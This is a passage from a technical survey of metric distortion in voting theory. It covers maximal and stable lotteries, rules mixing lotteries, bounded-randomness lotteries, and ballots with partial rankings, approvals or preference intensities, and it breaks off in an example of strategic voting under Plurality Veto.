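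In a two-player game, each player names a candidate, and a randomly drawn voter decides the winner by picking the candidate she prefers. If both players name the same candidate, each wins with probability 1/2. A *maximal lottery* is an equilibrium strategy of this game, a way of randomising over candidates that no opponent can beat more than half the time. Germain Kreweras proposed it as a voting rule in the 1960s. If one candidate wins every head-to-head majority contest, both players should name that candidate, so the lottery elects it for certain.

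Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three voters rank a, b, c, three rank b, c, a, three rank c, a, b, and a tenth ranks c, b, a. Then a beats b by 6 to 4, b beats c by 6 to 4, and c beats a by 7 to 3. The maximal lottery elects b with probability 1/2 and the other two with probability 1/4 each. If an opponent names a, the opponent wins with probability 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.5, and naming b or c does no better. The tenth voter favours c, but b gains most because b beats c.

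A maximal lottery is a lottery over candidates such that, for any given candidate, the probability that a random voter prefers that candidate to the one drawn is at most 1/2. This is a randomised version of what a majority winner guarantees, and Charikar and colleagues proved that it leads to the same distortion, 3.

Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala had shown that no other rule that uses only pairwise tallies can do better, and a construction by Cai and colleagues explains why. In it, voters rank a large number of candidates besides o in every possible order equally often. Half of the voters put o above all the others and half put it below them. Every pairwise contest is then a tie, so the tallies don't distinguish o from the other candidates, and a rule that uses only tallies almost certainly elects another candidate. The voters who rank o first are at o, 2 units from every other candidate,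 and the remaining voters are 1 unit from every candidate. The average distance is 1/2 to o and 3/2 to any other candidate, a ratio of 3.

Rules that only elect somebody's first choice face the same limit. Suppose every voter has a different favourite and all of them rank z second. Let z be at the centre of a star with arms of length 2, with a favourite at the end of each arm and its supporter halfway along. Each voter is 1 unit from z, 1 unit from her own favourite and 3 units from everyone else's. With n voters, any lottery over the favourites has a ratio of 3 − 2/n.

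These two elections suggest a way to improve on both rules, because each rule does well where the other does badly. In the star, z beats each favourite by n − 1 votes to 1, so the maximal lottery elects z and has a ratio of 1. In the election with tied contests, random dictatorship elects o half the time, so its average distance is 1. This is twice the distance to o, a ratio of 2, whereas a maximal lottery can have a ratio of 3.

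### From 2.753 to 2.5 by mixing rules

Charikar and colleagues were the first to turn this into a rule with distortion below 3 in every election. They showed that a maximal lottery has distortion close to 3 only if nearly half of the voters are clustered tightly around o. In that case, if clearly more than half of all voters prefer one candidate to another, some voter in the cluster must share that preference, so the preferred candidate can't be much farther from o than the other one.

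The second rule in the mixture, RaDiUS (random dictatorship on the weighted uncovered set), uses this fact. It has a threshold β between 1/2 and 1. Candidate a *covers* b if at least a share β of voters prefer a to b and if, for every candidate c that at least β prefer to a, at least β also prefer c to b. RaDiUS removes all covered candidates, draws a random voter and elects her favourite among those left. On its own, it doesn't achieve distortion below 3. The mixture runs a maximal lottery with probability about 55% and otherwise runs RaDiUS with a threshold drawn at random between 0.5 and about 0.876. The mixture's distortion is at most 2.753.

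That bound stood until August 2026, when Frank (2026) lowered it to 2.5 in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*. Ye independently found the same rule in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026). The rule keeps the maximal lottery but replaces RaDiUS with a lottery based on Simultaneous Veto, the deterministic rule in which all voters reduce candidates' scores at the same time. The new lottery, which Frank calls Integrated Veto, gives each candidate a probability proportional to its average score over the whole process, so a candidate that starts with a high score but reaches zero early can still be chosen.

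In the five-voter election from the previous section, a's points last until time 2/3, c's until 8/9 and b's until 1. Averaging the scores gives probabilities of 36/135 for a, 47/135 for b and 52/135 for c. The maximal lottery always elects b, because b beats each of the others by three votes to two. The final rule chooses between the two lotteries with equal probability, so it elects b about 67% of the time.

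The proof that the mixture has distortion at most 2.5 is short. Fix o and the numbers ρ, and choose any threshold t. Let I be the set of candidates with ρ at most t, and call the rest outsiders. In the biased metric, electing b costs voter v more than t in extra distance exactly when she ranks every member of I above b. Twice her distance to o is more than t whenever she ranks some outsider above o. Adding up over all thresholds turns the question about distances into a comparison of two quantities for each set I:

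- ℓ is the probability that a random voter ranks every member of I above the candidate that the lottery draws.
- q is the share of voters who rank some outsider above i, for the member i of I for whom this share is smallest.

If ℓ ≤ λq for every set I, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ.

For a maximal lottery, ℓ is at most 1/2, because every voter counted in ℓ prefers o to the drawn candidate, and on average at most half of voters do. Charikar and colleagues also proved that ℓ ≤ q.

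For Integrated Veto, let S be the outsiders' combined share of the points at some moment and B the share of voters who are then vetoing an outsider. If a voter ranks all of I above some outsider who still has points, her least preferred remaining candidate is an outsider. The share of such voters is therefore at most B, and a short interval of length dt adds at most 2SB dt to ℓ. Since S falls at rate B, the total is at most the square of the outsiders' initial share. This share is at most q, because anyone whose favourite is an outsider ranks that outsider above every member of I. So ℓ ≤ q².

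Mixing the two lotteries equally gives

$$\ell\;\le\;\tfrac12\,q^2+\tfrac12\min\!\big(q,\tfrac12\big)\;\le\;\tfrac34\,q$$

The last step holds for every q between 0 and 1, with equality at 1/2 and at 1. So λ = 3/4 and the distortion is at most 2.5.

Frank also showed that the analysis can't be improved. Suppose there are many candidates, each ranked first by at most a tiny share of voters. Slightly more than half the voters rank b second and a third, and the rest rank a second and b third. Each voter is 1 unit from a and from any candidate she prefers to a, and 3 units from every other candidate. The maximal lottery elects b, at an average distance of about 2, and Integrated Veto elects one of the favourites, at an average distance of about 3. The mixture's average distance is therefore about 2.5, compared with 1 for a.

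### Stable lotteries

The rules that followed change the game behind maximal lotteries instead of mixing rules. The defender now draws k candidates independently from a lottery, and the attacker names one. A random voter picks her favourite of the k + 1 candidates, and the attacker wins if she picks the attacker's candidate. The defender's best lottery is a *stable k-lottery*, and a maximal lottery is the case k = 1. To elect a single winner, the rule draws from the stable k-lottery once. Cheng, Jiang, Munagala and Wang introduced stable lotteries in 2020 for choosing committees.

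Against a stable k-lottery, no attacker wins with probability above 1/(k + 1). If the defender knew the attacker's lottery, the defender could draw k candidates from it, and each of the k + 1 draws would be equally likely to be the voter's favourite. By the minimax theorem, the defender can do just as well without knowing the attacker's lottery.

This limits the voters who do the most damage. A voter who ranks o first may be standing at o, in which case she adds nothing to the cost of o, but the lottery can still impose a large extra distance on her. With k = 1, up to half of the voters can rank o above everything in the lottery. With k = 2 at most a third can. Taking k much larger doesn't help, because the lottery then depends more and more on first places alone and approaches random dictatorship. Cai and colleagues proved that for k of at least 2 the distortion is exactly

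$$1+2\lambda_k,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1+(k-1)(k+1)^{-1/(k-1)}}{k}$$

This equals 7/3 for both k = 2 and k = 3 and increases afterwards, to about 2.58 at k = 10.

Proving Lᵥ ≤ λRᵥ for each voter separately would be enough, but this is impossible for a voter at o, because her Rᵥ is 0. Cai and colleagues add a correction to each voter's inequality, chosen so that the corrections average to zero over all voters.

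The cancellation comes from a property called *stationarity*. For k = 2, draw three candidates from a stable lottery, let a random voter choose her favourite, and the result has the same probabilities as a single draw. Take a candidate whose probability is p. It occupies any given one of the three draws with probability p, and it then beats the other two with probability at most 1/3. So the experiment returns it with probability at most 3 × p × 1/3 = p. This is true of every candidate, and both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so they must be equal. (Repeated draws of the same candidate count as separate copies, with ties broken at random.)

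Therefore, for any function Φ, the expected value of Φ(ρ) is the same for the random voter's favourite of three as for a single draw. For an individual voter the two can differ, and her correction is the expected Φ(ρ) of her favourite minus that of a single draw. A voter at o prefers candidates closer to o, so her favourite tends to have a smaller ρ than a single draw, and her correction is negative if Φ is increasing. Other voters have positive corrections, but they also have a positive Rᵥ that can offset them.

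The size of the correction depends on how a voter v orders the candidates. Place the candidates along a line from 0 to 1, from v's least favourite to her favourite, and give each a stretch as long as its probability. A uniformly random point s on the line is then a draw from the lottery. Let ρ(s) be the number of the candidate at s, and let m(s) be the smallest number among the candidates at or below s. In the biased metric, Lᵥ is the average of m(s), and the gap ρ(s) − m(s) is at most Rᵥ. For k = 2, the argument goes as follows.

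1. Compare a single draw with whichever of three draws has the smallest ρ. No voter's ranking affects this comparison, so one can choose Φ to make the expected difference in Φ equal to the average of ρ(s). The choice is Φ′(t) = 1/(1 − (1 − F(t))²), where F(t) is the probability that a draw has ρ of at most t.
2. Compare v's favourite of the three draws with the one that has the smallest ρ. If her favourite is at s, the other two are random points below s. With the same Φ, the expected difference is at most the integral of 3s(ρ(s) − m(s)).
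3. Combine the two comparisons with Lᵥ:

$$L_v+\text{correction}_v\;\le\;\int_0^1(3s-1)\big(\rho(s)-m(s)\big)\,ds\;\le\;R_v\int_{1/3}^{1}(3s-1)\,ds\;=\;\tfrac23R_v$$

The factor 3s − 1 is negative when s < 1/3, so dropping that part of the integral only raises the bound. After averaging over the voters, the corrections vanish and the average of Lᵥ is at most 2/3 of the average of Rᵥ, so the distortion is at most 1 + 4/3 = 7/3. The function Φ requires the lottery to have some chance of drawing a candidate with ρ = 0. If there is none, Cai and colleagues add a tiny probability of drawing o and let that probability shrink to zero.

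The game behind a stable 2-lottery depends only on how often each candidate is the favourite within each group of three, so the rule never has to look at a full ranking. Cai and colleagues prove that no rule using only the rankings within triples can do better than 7/3, again by hiding o. A quarter of the voters now rank o first, and the other three quarters rank it above exactly a third of the remaining candidates. In any triple that includes o, it comes first, second and third equally often, so a rule limited to triples can't identify it. Voters who rank o first are at o and 2 units from everybody else. The others are 1 unit from o and from any candidate they prefer to it, and 3 units from the rest. The average distance is 3/4 to o and 7/4 to any other candidate, a ratio of 7/3. Data on groups of four candidates lower the limit to 11/5, and another lottery of this type achieves it.

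### From 7/3 to 2.1248

Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, makes the number of the defender's draws random. The number is 1, 2, 9 or 10, with fixed probabilities found by a computer search. The lottery has to be stable against the whole distribution of this number, and mixing separate stable lotteries for each number doesn't generally achieve this. Cai and colleagues report that a later version of Shah's work lowers the upper bound to roughly 2.136. Shah also proved that no choice of probabilities for the number of draws gets below 2.136.

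If a voter prefers the attacker's candidate to a single draw from the lottery with probability r, she prefers it to all k independent draws with probability rᵏ. Cai and colleagues generalised the game further by replacing rᵏ with g(r), where g is any continuous function that never decreases. The defender's best strategy is then a *g-stable lottery*. The choice of g determines how much weight the rule gives to different parts of a ranking. If g(r) = r, the result is a maximal lottery, which gives weight to candidates who do moderately well with many voters. If g stays near zero until r is close to 1, the rule gives weight mainly to candidates whom voters rank above nearly all others.

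With a suitable g, the distortion is at most 2.1248. Cai and colleagues found the shape of g by working out which properties it needs in difficult elections. In one of these elections, o has no chance of winning, although some voters rank it first. There can be many such voters unless g(1) is well above the average value of g, and each of them adds to the lottery's extra distance but not to the voters' distance from o. In another, o can win, but some voters rank distant candidates above it. A computer then checked that the chosen g satisfies every inequality in the proof.

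No g-stable lottery has distortion below 2.1232. Cai and colleagues then used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify that the best distortion in this family lies between 2.12465 and 2.12466. Shah credits the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol with obtaining the proofs under the author's guidance. Cai and colleagues credit the same model, and later GPT-6 Astra, with the main ideas in their proofs.

A list of known bounds by Seddighin and Seddighin, published after both papers, still gives 2.1248 as the best upper bound. This is about 0.012 above the lower bound of 2.1126, and a better choice of g can't close the gap. Closing it will require either a higher lower bound or a different kind of rule. Cai and colleagues doubt that a natural rule could match 2.1126 exactly, because the election that gives this number is so peculiar.

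### Lotteries over two candidates

All the lotteries above may give some probability to many candidates, possibly including some whom most voters find unacceptable. Such lotteries are also hard to explain and audit. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026), Cai, Gao, Ramakrishnan and Wang asked whether a rule could pick a short list and draw the winner from it with equal probabilities. They proved that a list of some fixed length, regardless of the number of voters and candidates, is enough to guarantee distortion below 3, and conjectured that two names are enough. *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting* (2026), by Jia and Peng, gives a general method for shortening lotteries that yields a list of 164 names, possibly with repeats.

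Seddighin and Seddighin reduced the number of candidates to two by allowing unequal probabilities. The method is easiest to follow when half of the voters share a favourite, b. The second candidate, a, is the winner of a version of Plurality Veto in which all voters take part but only the other half's first-place votes count as points. The average cost of o is α + β, where α comes from b's supporters and β from everyone else.

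The cost of a is at most α + β + 4β. As with Plurality Veto, the winner's extra distance is at most twice the average distance from o of the voters whose points were removed. Those voters now make up only half the electorate, so their average distance from o is 2β, which gives the 4β term.

The cost of b is at most α + β + 2α. Each of b's supporters is at least as close to b as to o, so the distance between b and o is at most twice that supporter's distance from o. These supporters are on average 2α from o, so b and o are at most 4α apart. Only the other half of the electorate can be farther from b than from o, by at most 4α each, which adds at most 2α to the cost.

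Electing b with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3 therefore has an expected social cost of at most α + β + (4/3)(α + β), a ratio of 7/3. The two candidates do badly in different circumstances, as do the two halves of the earlier mixtures. If a share r of voters rank b first, the same approach gives a ratio of at most 3 − 2r²/(1 − r + r²). This bound is 2.978 when r is 10%, and it is close to 3 when no candidate has a substantial share of first places.

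The proof for all elections is much longer, and the improvement it guarantees is extremely small. If ε is the amount by which the bound falls below 3, you would have to take the natural logarithm of 1/ε more than 4,000 times in a row to get down to 1. Seddighin and Seddighin didn't try to optimise this constant. Their rule can compute the best two-candidate lottery for any ballots in reasonable time, so it may do much better in practice than the guarantee suggests.

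No lottery over two candidates can guarantee distortion below 7/3. Suppose the lottery is between x and y, and a share θ of voters prefer some third candidate c to both. Let every voter be 1 unit from c and from any candidate she prefers to c, and 3 units from any candidate she likes less. The average distance is then 1 to c and at least 1 + 2θ to the lottery's winner, so the distortion is at least 1 + 2θ. In some elections, every pair of candidates has a third that a share of at least 2/3 of voters, or arbitrarily close to 2/3, prefer to both. Every two-candidate lottery in those elections therefore has distortion of at least 7/3 or arbitrarily close to it. Seddighin and Seddighin take the link between distortion and such third candidates from work by Peters. Cai, Gao, Ramakrishnan and Wang conjectured that a fair coin toss between two well-chosen candidates always achieves distortion below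 3, but this remains open.

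## Ballots that say less or more than a ranking

With full rankings from honest voters, a deterministic rule can guarantee distortion 3 and a lottery about 2.12. Voters often report much less, because ranking twenty candidates is hard. A rule may also have more information than rankings, such as the candidates' positions or some sign of how strongly each voter feels. Throughout this section, m is the number of candidates and all voters are honest.

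### Favourites only

Plurality has distortion 2m − 1, and no deterministic rule does better with single-candidate ballots. More generally, *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (Kempe, 2019) proves that if ballots show only k positions of each ranking, such as the top k or the bottom k, every deterministic rule has distortion of at least 2m/k − 1.

*Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (Sun and Zhu, 2026) gives a short proof of a lower bound on distortion when voters list only their top k candidates. Arrange the m candidates in a circle and have each of m voters list k neighbouring candidates, starting from a different place, so that every candidate is on k ballots. Whichever candidate w the rule elects, the ballots allow all the other candidates to share a single point 2 units from w, with the m − k voters who left w off their ballots at that point and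 the k voters who listed w halfway between it and w. The total distance is then 2(m − k) + k to w and only k to any other candidate, so the distortion is at least 2m/k − 1.

A lottery avoids most of this loss. Random dictatorship has distortion 3 − 2/n with n voters. Kempe found another rule using only favourites that has distortion 3 − 2/m with m candidates, which is lower when voters outnumber candidates. Gross, Anshelevich and Xia had already proved that no lottery based on favourites can have lower distortion. One lottery that reaches this bound gives each candidate c a probability proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is c's share of first-place votes. In a two-way race, a candidate with 60% of the votes wins with probability 69%.

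The proof compares each candidate c with the best candidate, o. Electing c instead of o adds at most d(c, o) to a voter's distance and adds nothing for c's supporters, who are a share p of the voters, so the average distance rises by at most (1 − p)·d(c, o). The rule elects c with probability p/((1 − p)·S), where S is the sum of p/(1 − p) over all candidates, so c adds at most p·d(c, o)/S to the expected average distance. Each supporter of c is at least d(c, o)/2 from o, so the terms p·d(c, o) add up to at most twice the average distance to o. The distortion is therefore at most 1 + 2/S. S is smallest when all m candidates have equal support, where it equals m/(m − 1) and the bound is 3 − 2/m.

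Kempe notes that earlier rules could combine any two of three properties: low distortion, short ballots and a deterministic choice of winner. Random dictatorship relies on chance, Copeland needs full rankings, and plurality has high distortion. The lower bound shows that no rule has all three properties. Other kinds of short ballot don't help much either. If each voter sends b bits that depend only on her ranking, a deterministic rule has distortion at least (2m − 4)/b − 1. Naming one of 100 candidates takes seven bits, and any deterministic rule using seven-bit ballots has distortion at least 27, compared with 199 for plurality.

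### Two names or more

Sun and Zhu found the lowest distortion that a deterministic rule can guarantee when each voter ranks only her top two choices.

| Candidates | One name per ballot | Two names per ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3.83 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.12 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 | 19 | 9 |

With six or more candidates and two names per ballot, the best achievable distortion is exactly m − 1, about half of plurality's. A simple rule achieves this by electing any candidate with at least half of the first places, and otherwise the candidate who appears on the most ballots. Since every ballot has two names, the candidate on the most ballots appears on a share t ≥ 2/m of them. When all the other candidates are at the same point, this candidate's ratio is 2/t − 1, which is at most m − 1.

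The majority clause prevents a different kind of bad outcome. Suppose 90 of 100 voters name o first and w second, and the other ten name w first and someone else second. Candidate w is on every ballot, and o is on only 90. If the 90 voters stand at o, 2 units from w, and the ten stand halfway between o and w, the total distance is 190 to w and 10 to o, so electing w would have distortion 19. Sun and Zhu proved that, for ballots with two names, every worst case has one of these two shapes, in which either all candidates except the winner share a point or all the other candidates are equally far from the best one.

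This simplification fails for longer lists, and the exact values are unknown. For ballots that rank the top k candidates, Kempe gave a version of the Copeland rule with distortion of at most 79m/k. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos lowered the bound to 6m/k + 1 in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021). A deterministic rule can therefore guarantee constant distortion if voters rank a fixed fraction of the candidates, but the constant may be large. The bound is 13 when voters rank half of them. Sun and Zhu mention that New York City lets voters rank five candidates and San Francisco ten. If voters rank five of 20 candidates, every deterministic rule has distortion of at least 7.

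Partial rankings help lotteries surprisingly little. Anshelevich and colleagues report in their survey that when voters rank only their top k of m candidates, and k is less than m/2, no lottery can guarantee distortion below 3 − 2/⌊m/k⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 candidates and ten names per ballot, this lower bound is 2.8, while a lottery that uses only voters' favourites can already guarantee 2.98.

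### Approval after a poll

On an approval ballot, a voter lists the candidates she finds acceptable without ranking them. If every voter approves every candidate, the ballots carry no information, and according to the survey, electing the candidate with the most approvals has unbounded distortion.

Approval voting can achieve constant metric distortion if voters have seen a poll of first choices. In *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (2026), Frank and Peters have each voter go down her ranking and approve candidates until those she has approved hold at least a fixed share s of all first choices. The candidate with the most approvals wins. This guarantees that at least a share s of voters approve the winner. If we draw a candidate at random in proportion to first choices, each voter approves that candidate with probability at least s. The expected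 share of voters who approve the drawn candidate is therefore at least s, so some candidate has at least that share of approvals.

The poll also links voters who disagree. Let a be the winner and b the best candidate, and suppose voter i approves a while voter j approves neither a nor b. The candidates i ranks above a hold less than a share s of first choices, so a and those below it hold more than 1 − s. The candidates j approves hold at least s, so the two groups must share some candidate c. Voter i likes c no more than a, and voter j prefers c to b. The pairing condition that guarantees distortion 3 for rankings uses similar links. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), the approval protocol has distortion 2 + √5, about 4.24, the same as Munagala and Wang's rule achieves using the tally of every head-to-head contest.

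### When candidates' positions are public

Anshelevich and Zhu (2018), in *Ordinal Approximation for Social Choice, Matching, and Facility Location Problems*, give the rule the distance between each pair of candidates. They argue that the possible sites for a store are public even if its customers' addresses are not, and that voting records and public statements reveal roughly where politicians stand. Their rule needs only a single-candidate ballot from each voter.

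1. Treat each voter as if she stood exactly at her favourite's position.
2. For each candidate, add up the distances from these stand-in positions. The rule can calculate them exactly, since they are distances between candidates.
3. Elect the candidate with the smallest total.

In the earlier election where plurality elects r, the forty votes for the four rival candidates give r a total of 80, and r's eleven votes give each rival only 22, so r loses. The rule can also elect a candidate no voter named. In the star from the section on lotteries, with n voters, the compromise z has a total of 2n, while each favourite has 4(n − 1).

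The distortion is at most 3. Let w be the winner, o the best candidate and t(v) voter v's favourite. Then

$$SC(w)\le\sum_v d(v,t(v))+\sum_v d(t(v),w)\le\sum_v d(v,t(v))+\sum_v d(t(v),o)\le 3\,SC(o)$$

The first step is the triangle inequality. The second holds because w has the smallest total distance from the stand-in positions. The last holds because t(v) is v's favourite, so d(v, t(v)) ≤ d(v, o), and the triangle inequality then gives d(t(v), o) ≤ 2d(v, o).

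A rule given the candidates' positions therefore needs only each voter's favourite to match the guarantee possible with full rankings. But even with both positions and full rankings, a deterministic rule can't guarantee a distortion below 3. When two candidates, a and b, split the voters evenly, a ranking gives only the voter's favourite, and the distance between the candidates fixes only the scale of the map. Neither shows whether a's supporters are located at a or halfway to b.

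Knowing the candidates' positions helps more if the aim is to keep the median voter's distance small. No deterministic rule based on rankings alone has distortion below 5 on this measure, and Anshelevich and Zhu reach 3. They need only each candidate's ranking of the other candidates by distance, which the ballots already contain when the candidates are themselves voters. Suppose p beats y in a majority contest. At least half the voters are then at least d(y, p)/2 from y, and so is the median voter. If w is no farther from y than p is, the median distance to w exceeds the median distance to y by at most d(y, p), so it is at most three times as large. There is always a candidate w that, for each rival y, either beats or ties y directly or is no farther from y than some p that beats y. The total distance to this candidate is also within a factor of 5 of the best.

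### Approvals that reveal strength

A deterministic rule needs some evidence of how strong voters' preferences are to get distortion below 3. In *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals*, Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023) ask each voter to approve every candidate who is at most τ times as far from her as her favourite. The rule again knows the candidates' positions. It estimates a voter's distance to a candidate as the distance between that candidate and the nearest candidate she approved, and elects the candidate with the smallest total. If τ is 1, a voter without ties approves only her favourite, and the rule is the same as Anshelevich and Zhu's.

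The distortion is at most the larger of τ and 2 + 1/τ. A voter who approves o contributes nothing to o's total, and every candidate she approves is at most τ times as far from her as o is. A voter who doesn't approve o is at most 1/τ times as far from her favourite as from o. Her approved candidates are therefore closer to her than o is, and the distance between her favourite and o is at most 1 + 1/τ times her distance to o. The two bounds are equal at τ = 1 + √2, about 2.41, and the resulting distortion is also 1 + √2. No deterministic rule can do better with this information.

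If the rule also receives full rankings, the best distortion is between 2 and 2.41. With rankings and approvals but no candidate positions, it is between 2.41 and 3. These approvals alone are nearly useless, because the distortion grows in proportion to the number of voters.

### Passion

*Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) adds one bit to each comparison between two candidates. A voter v who prefers a to b also reports whether the *strength* of that preference, d(v, b)/d(v, a), exceeds a threshold τ. In the two-voter example that forces deterministic rules to distortion 3, this bit distinguishes the voter located at a candidate from the voter halfway between the two, so the rule correctly elects the first voter's favourite.

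With two candidates, the best threshold is again 1 + √2. A strong preference then counts as about 2.41 votes and a mild one as one vote, and the distortion is 2√2 − 1, about 1.83. No deterministic rule can do better with that threshold. Two kinds of election still cause trouble, here with a at 0 and b at 1:

- Half the voters stand at b and half at 0.293, just close enough to a to report a strong preference for it. The vote is a tie, and if a wins, the average distance is 0.646 instead of 0.354.
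- Half the voters stand at the midpoint and narrowly favour a, and half stand at 1.707. Those at 1.707 are so far from both candidates that their preference for b registers as mild, although a's victory costs each of them a full unit. If a wins the tie, the average distance is 1.104 instead of 0.604.

Knowing which voters feel strongly can be more useful than knowing every voter's preference. With two candidates, the distortion is 2 if only voters with a preference strength above 2 vote, compared with 3 if everyone votes without indicating strength.

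With more than two candidates, Abramowitz and colleagues run these weighted contests between all pairs and elect a candidate from the uncovered set. With one threshold, this guarantees a distortion of at most 3.35, better than the 4.24 then known for rankings. Plurality Matching has since achieved 3 from rankings alone, but weighted contests can still do better with finer grades. If voters distinguish mild, strong and very strong preferences, with thresholds near 1.9 and 3.2, the guarantee improves to 2.63 for any number of candidates. This requires a grade for every pair of candidates, although Abramowitz and colleagues think grades for the front-runners would be enough in practice.

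Even exact preference strengths don't always identify the best candidate. They lower the distortion to 2 in general and to √2 with two candidates, where no rule can do better. A strength is the ratio of a voter's distances to two candidates, so it doesn't show how large those distances are. Suppose the candidates are at 0 and 1 on a line. Voters at 0.293 and 1.707 both prefer their closer candidate by a factor of 2.41, but the difference between the two distances is 0.414 for the first voter and 1 for the second.

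### Marks on a ranking

A less demanding ballot keeps the ranking and lets a voter mark the big gaps in it. Kahng and colleagues proposed this format, and Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) study it in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*. A vegetarian and an omnivore might both rank pizza above a burger and a burger above steak, but only the vegetarian would mark the step after pizza. A voter marks the step between two consecutively ranked candidates when her distance to the nearer one is at most α times her distance to the other, with α between 0 and 1. For α = 1/2, a mark means that the next candidate is at least twice as far away.

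The value of the ballot depends on what an unmarked step means. If marking is voluntary, voters may leave every step unmarked, and the worst case remains 3. If it is mandatory, an unmarked step shows that the next candidate is less than 1/α times as far away. Abbaszadeh and colleagues prove that the distortion of deterministic rules is then at least

$$1+2\max\left(\alpha,\;\frac{1-\alpha^{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}}{1+\alpha^{\lfloor m/2\rfloor}}\right)$$

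For α = 1/2, this is 2 with two candidates and 2.88 with ten, and it approaches 3 as the number of candidates grows, because small gaps between consecutive candidates compound. If two voters submit opposite rankings of ten candidates with no marks, one of them may be indifferent among all ten, while the other's distances nearly double at each of the first five steps. Her sixth choice is then about 32 times as far from her as her favourite.

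Early marks prevent this build-up. Abbaszadeh and colleagues give a rule whose guarantee depends on the voter whose first mark is furthest down her ballot. For α = 1/2, the distortion is at most 2.5 if every voter's first mark comes right after her second choice, 2.65 if it comes after her third and 2.86 if it comes after her fourth. They expect early marks to be common, since people tend to divide candidates into a few they like and many they don't.

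The rule modifies Plurality Matching, in which each voter in effect gives one point to her favourite. A voter whose first mark follows her second choice instead gives 0.6 points to her favourite and 0.4 to her second choice. If the mark follows her third choice, the shares are about 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17. The winner is a candidate for whom the points can be matched to voters so that each voter receives points only from candidates she likes no more than the winner. Points given to the best candidate add nothing to the bound, so it helps to spread them over all the candidates who might be best in a voter's eyes. If her favourite is the best candidate, the points she gave to others add little to the bound, because the unmarked steps keep those candidates fairly close to her.

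Voluntary marks can also matter a great deal in particular elections, even though they don't improve the worst case. Suppose voter 1 ranks a above b with a mark and voter 2 ranks b above a without one. Electing a has distortion of at most 1 + 2α, which is 2 for α = 1/2, and electing b has distortion 3. The rankings alone give no reason to prefer a to b, so a rule that uses only them may elect b. Abbaszadeh and colleagues call the ratio between the two distortions, here 1.5, the *price of ignoring intensities*. In the worst case with voluntary marks, this ratio is at least 3/(1 + 2α^⌊m/2⌋), which approaches 3 as the number of candidates m grows.

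### Distances, and whether voters know them

A rule could also ask voters for numbers. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis et al., 2019) allows a few queries, each asking a voter for her exact utility for one candidate. The utilities need not fit any metric, and in this setting deterministic rules that use only rankings have distortion of order m². With a number of queries per voter of order (log m)², the distortion falls to a constant. The paper leaves metric preferences to future work. *On the Distortion of Committee Election with 1-Euclidean Preferences* (2024) uses distance queries to elect committees when voters and candidates lie on a line.

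Shah cites results by Mandal and colleagues showing that, in the same utility setting, a deterministic rule can reach distortion d with m/d bits per voter, up to logarithmic factors. A rule can therefore guarantee constant distortion with messages shorter than a full ranking, provided they carry some information about utilities. Kempe's limit on coded ballots doesn't apply here because it assumes that a message depends only on the ranking.

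Exact preference strengths and one exact distance from each voter would determine every distance between voters and candidates, as would location ballots if the candidates' positions are known. Either way, the distortion falls to 1.

All of this assumes that voters know their distances, which Kempe questions. Software agents voting on a mostly economic matter may be able to calculate what each outcome is worth to them. It is much less realistic to expect people to measure their distance from a politician in an abstract space of opinions, and a ranking may be all they can report.

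Abramowitz and colleagues agree that the exact strength of people's preferences usually can't be obtained, but argue that people can easily say whether they prefer one option strongly. Donations, attendance at rallies and response times in surveys also give a rough idea of preference strength. With two candidates, the rule needs only the number of strong and mild supporters on each side.

Voters may well disagree about what "strongly" means, but a variant of their argument shows that this needn't ruin the guarantee. Take two candidates and count a strong preference as two votes. Suppose that everyone who reports a strong preference is at least twice as far from the other candidate, and everyone who reports a mild one is at most three times as far. In between, voters may report either. Let a be the winner and D the distance between a and b. The triangle inequality gives these limits:

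| Voter's report | Her distance to a is at most |
|---|---|
| Strongly prefers a | 2d(v, b) − D |
| Mildly prefers a | 2d(v, b) − D/2 |
| Mildly prefers b | 2d(v, b) + D/2 |
| Strongly prefers b | 2d(v, b) + D |

Each vote for a subtracts D/2 and each vote for b adds D/2. Since a has at least as many votes as b, the total distance to a is at most twice the total distance to b. Even coarse and inconsistent marks lower the distortion from 3 to 2 in a two-way race. A rule that uses mandatory marks on a long ranking depends more on voters' accuracy, because it also relies on the size of every gap they leave unmarked.

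The table gives the best known guarantees for honest voters, for deterministic rules unless it mentions a lottery.

| Information the rule receives | Best known distortion |
|---|---|
| Favourite | 2m − 1; 3 − 2/m by lottery |
| First and second choice | m − 1 for six or more candidates |
| Top k choices | at most 6m/k + 1, and no rule gets below 2m/k − 1 |
| Approvals after a poll of first choices | 4.24 |
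| Full ranking | 3; 2.1248 by lottery |
| Favourite, with candidates' positions known | 3 |
| Ranking with mandatory marks for a doubling of distance, first mark after the second choice | 2.5 |
| Approvals within 2.41 times the distance to the favourite, with candidates' positions known | 2.41 |
| Exact strengths for every pair | 2; 1.41 with two candidates |
| Strong or mild preference, two candidates only | 1.83 |
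| Exact locations of voters and candidates | 1 |

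## Strategy-proof rules when every ranking is possible

The guarantees so far assume that voters fill in their ballots honestly, but the rules that achieve them often reward dishonesty. Under Plurality Veto, for example, candidates get one point for each first-place vote, and voters then take turns removing a point from the candidate they like least among those with points left. Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and take their turns in that order.

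| Voter | True ranking | Points before her turn (a, b, c) | Removes a point from | Points if voter 3 reports a, c, b | Removes a point from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 1, 1, 1 | c | 2, 1, 0 | b |
| 2 | b, c, a | 1, 1, 0 | a | 2, 0, 0 | a |
| 3 | c, a, b | 0, 1, 0 | b | 1, 0, 0 | a |

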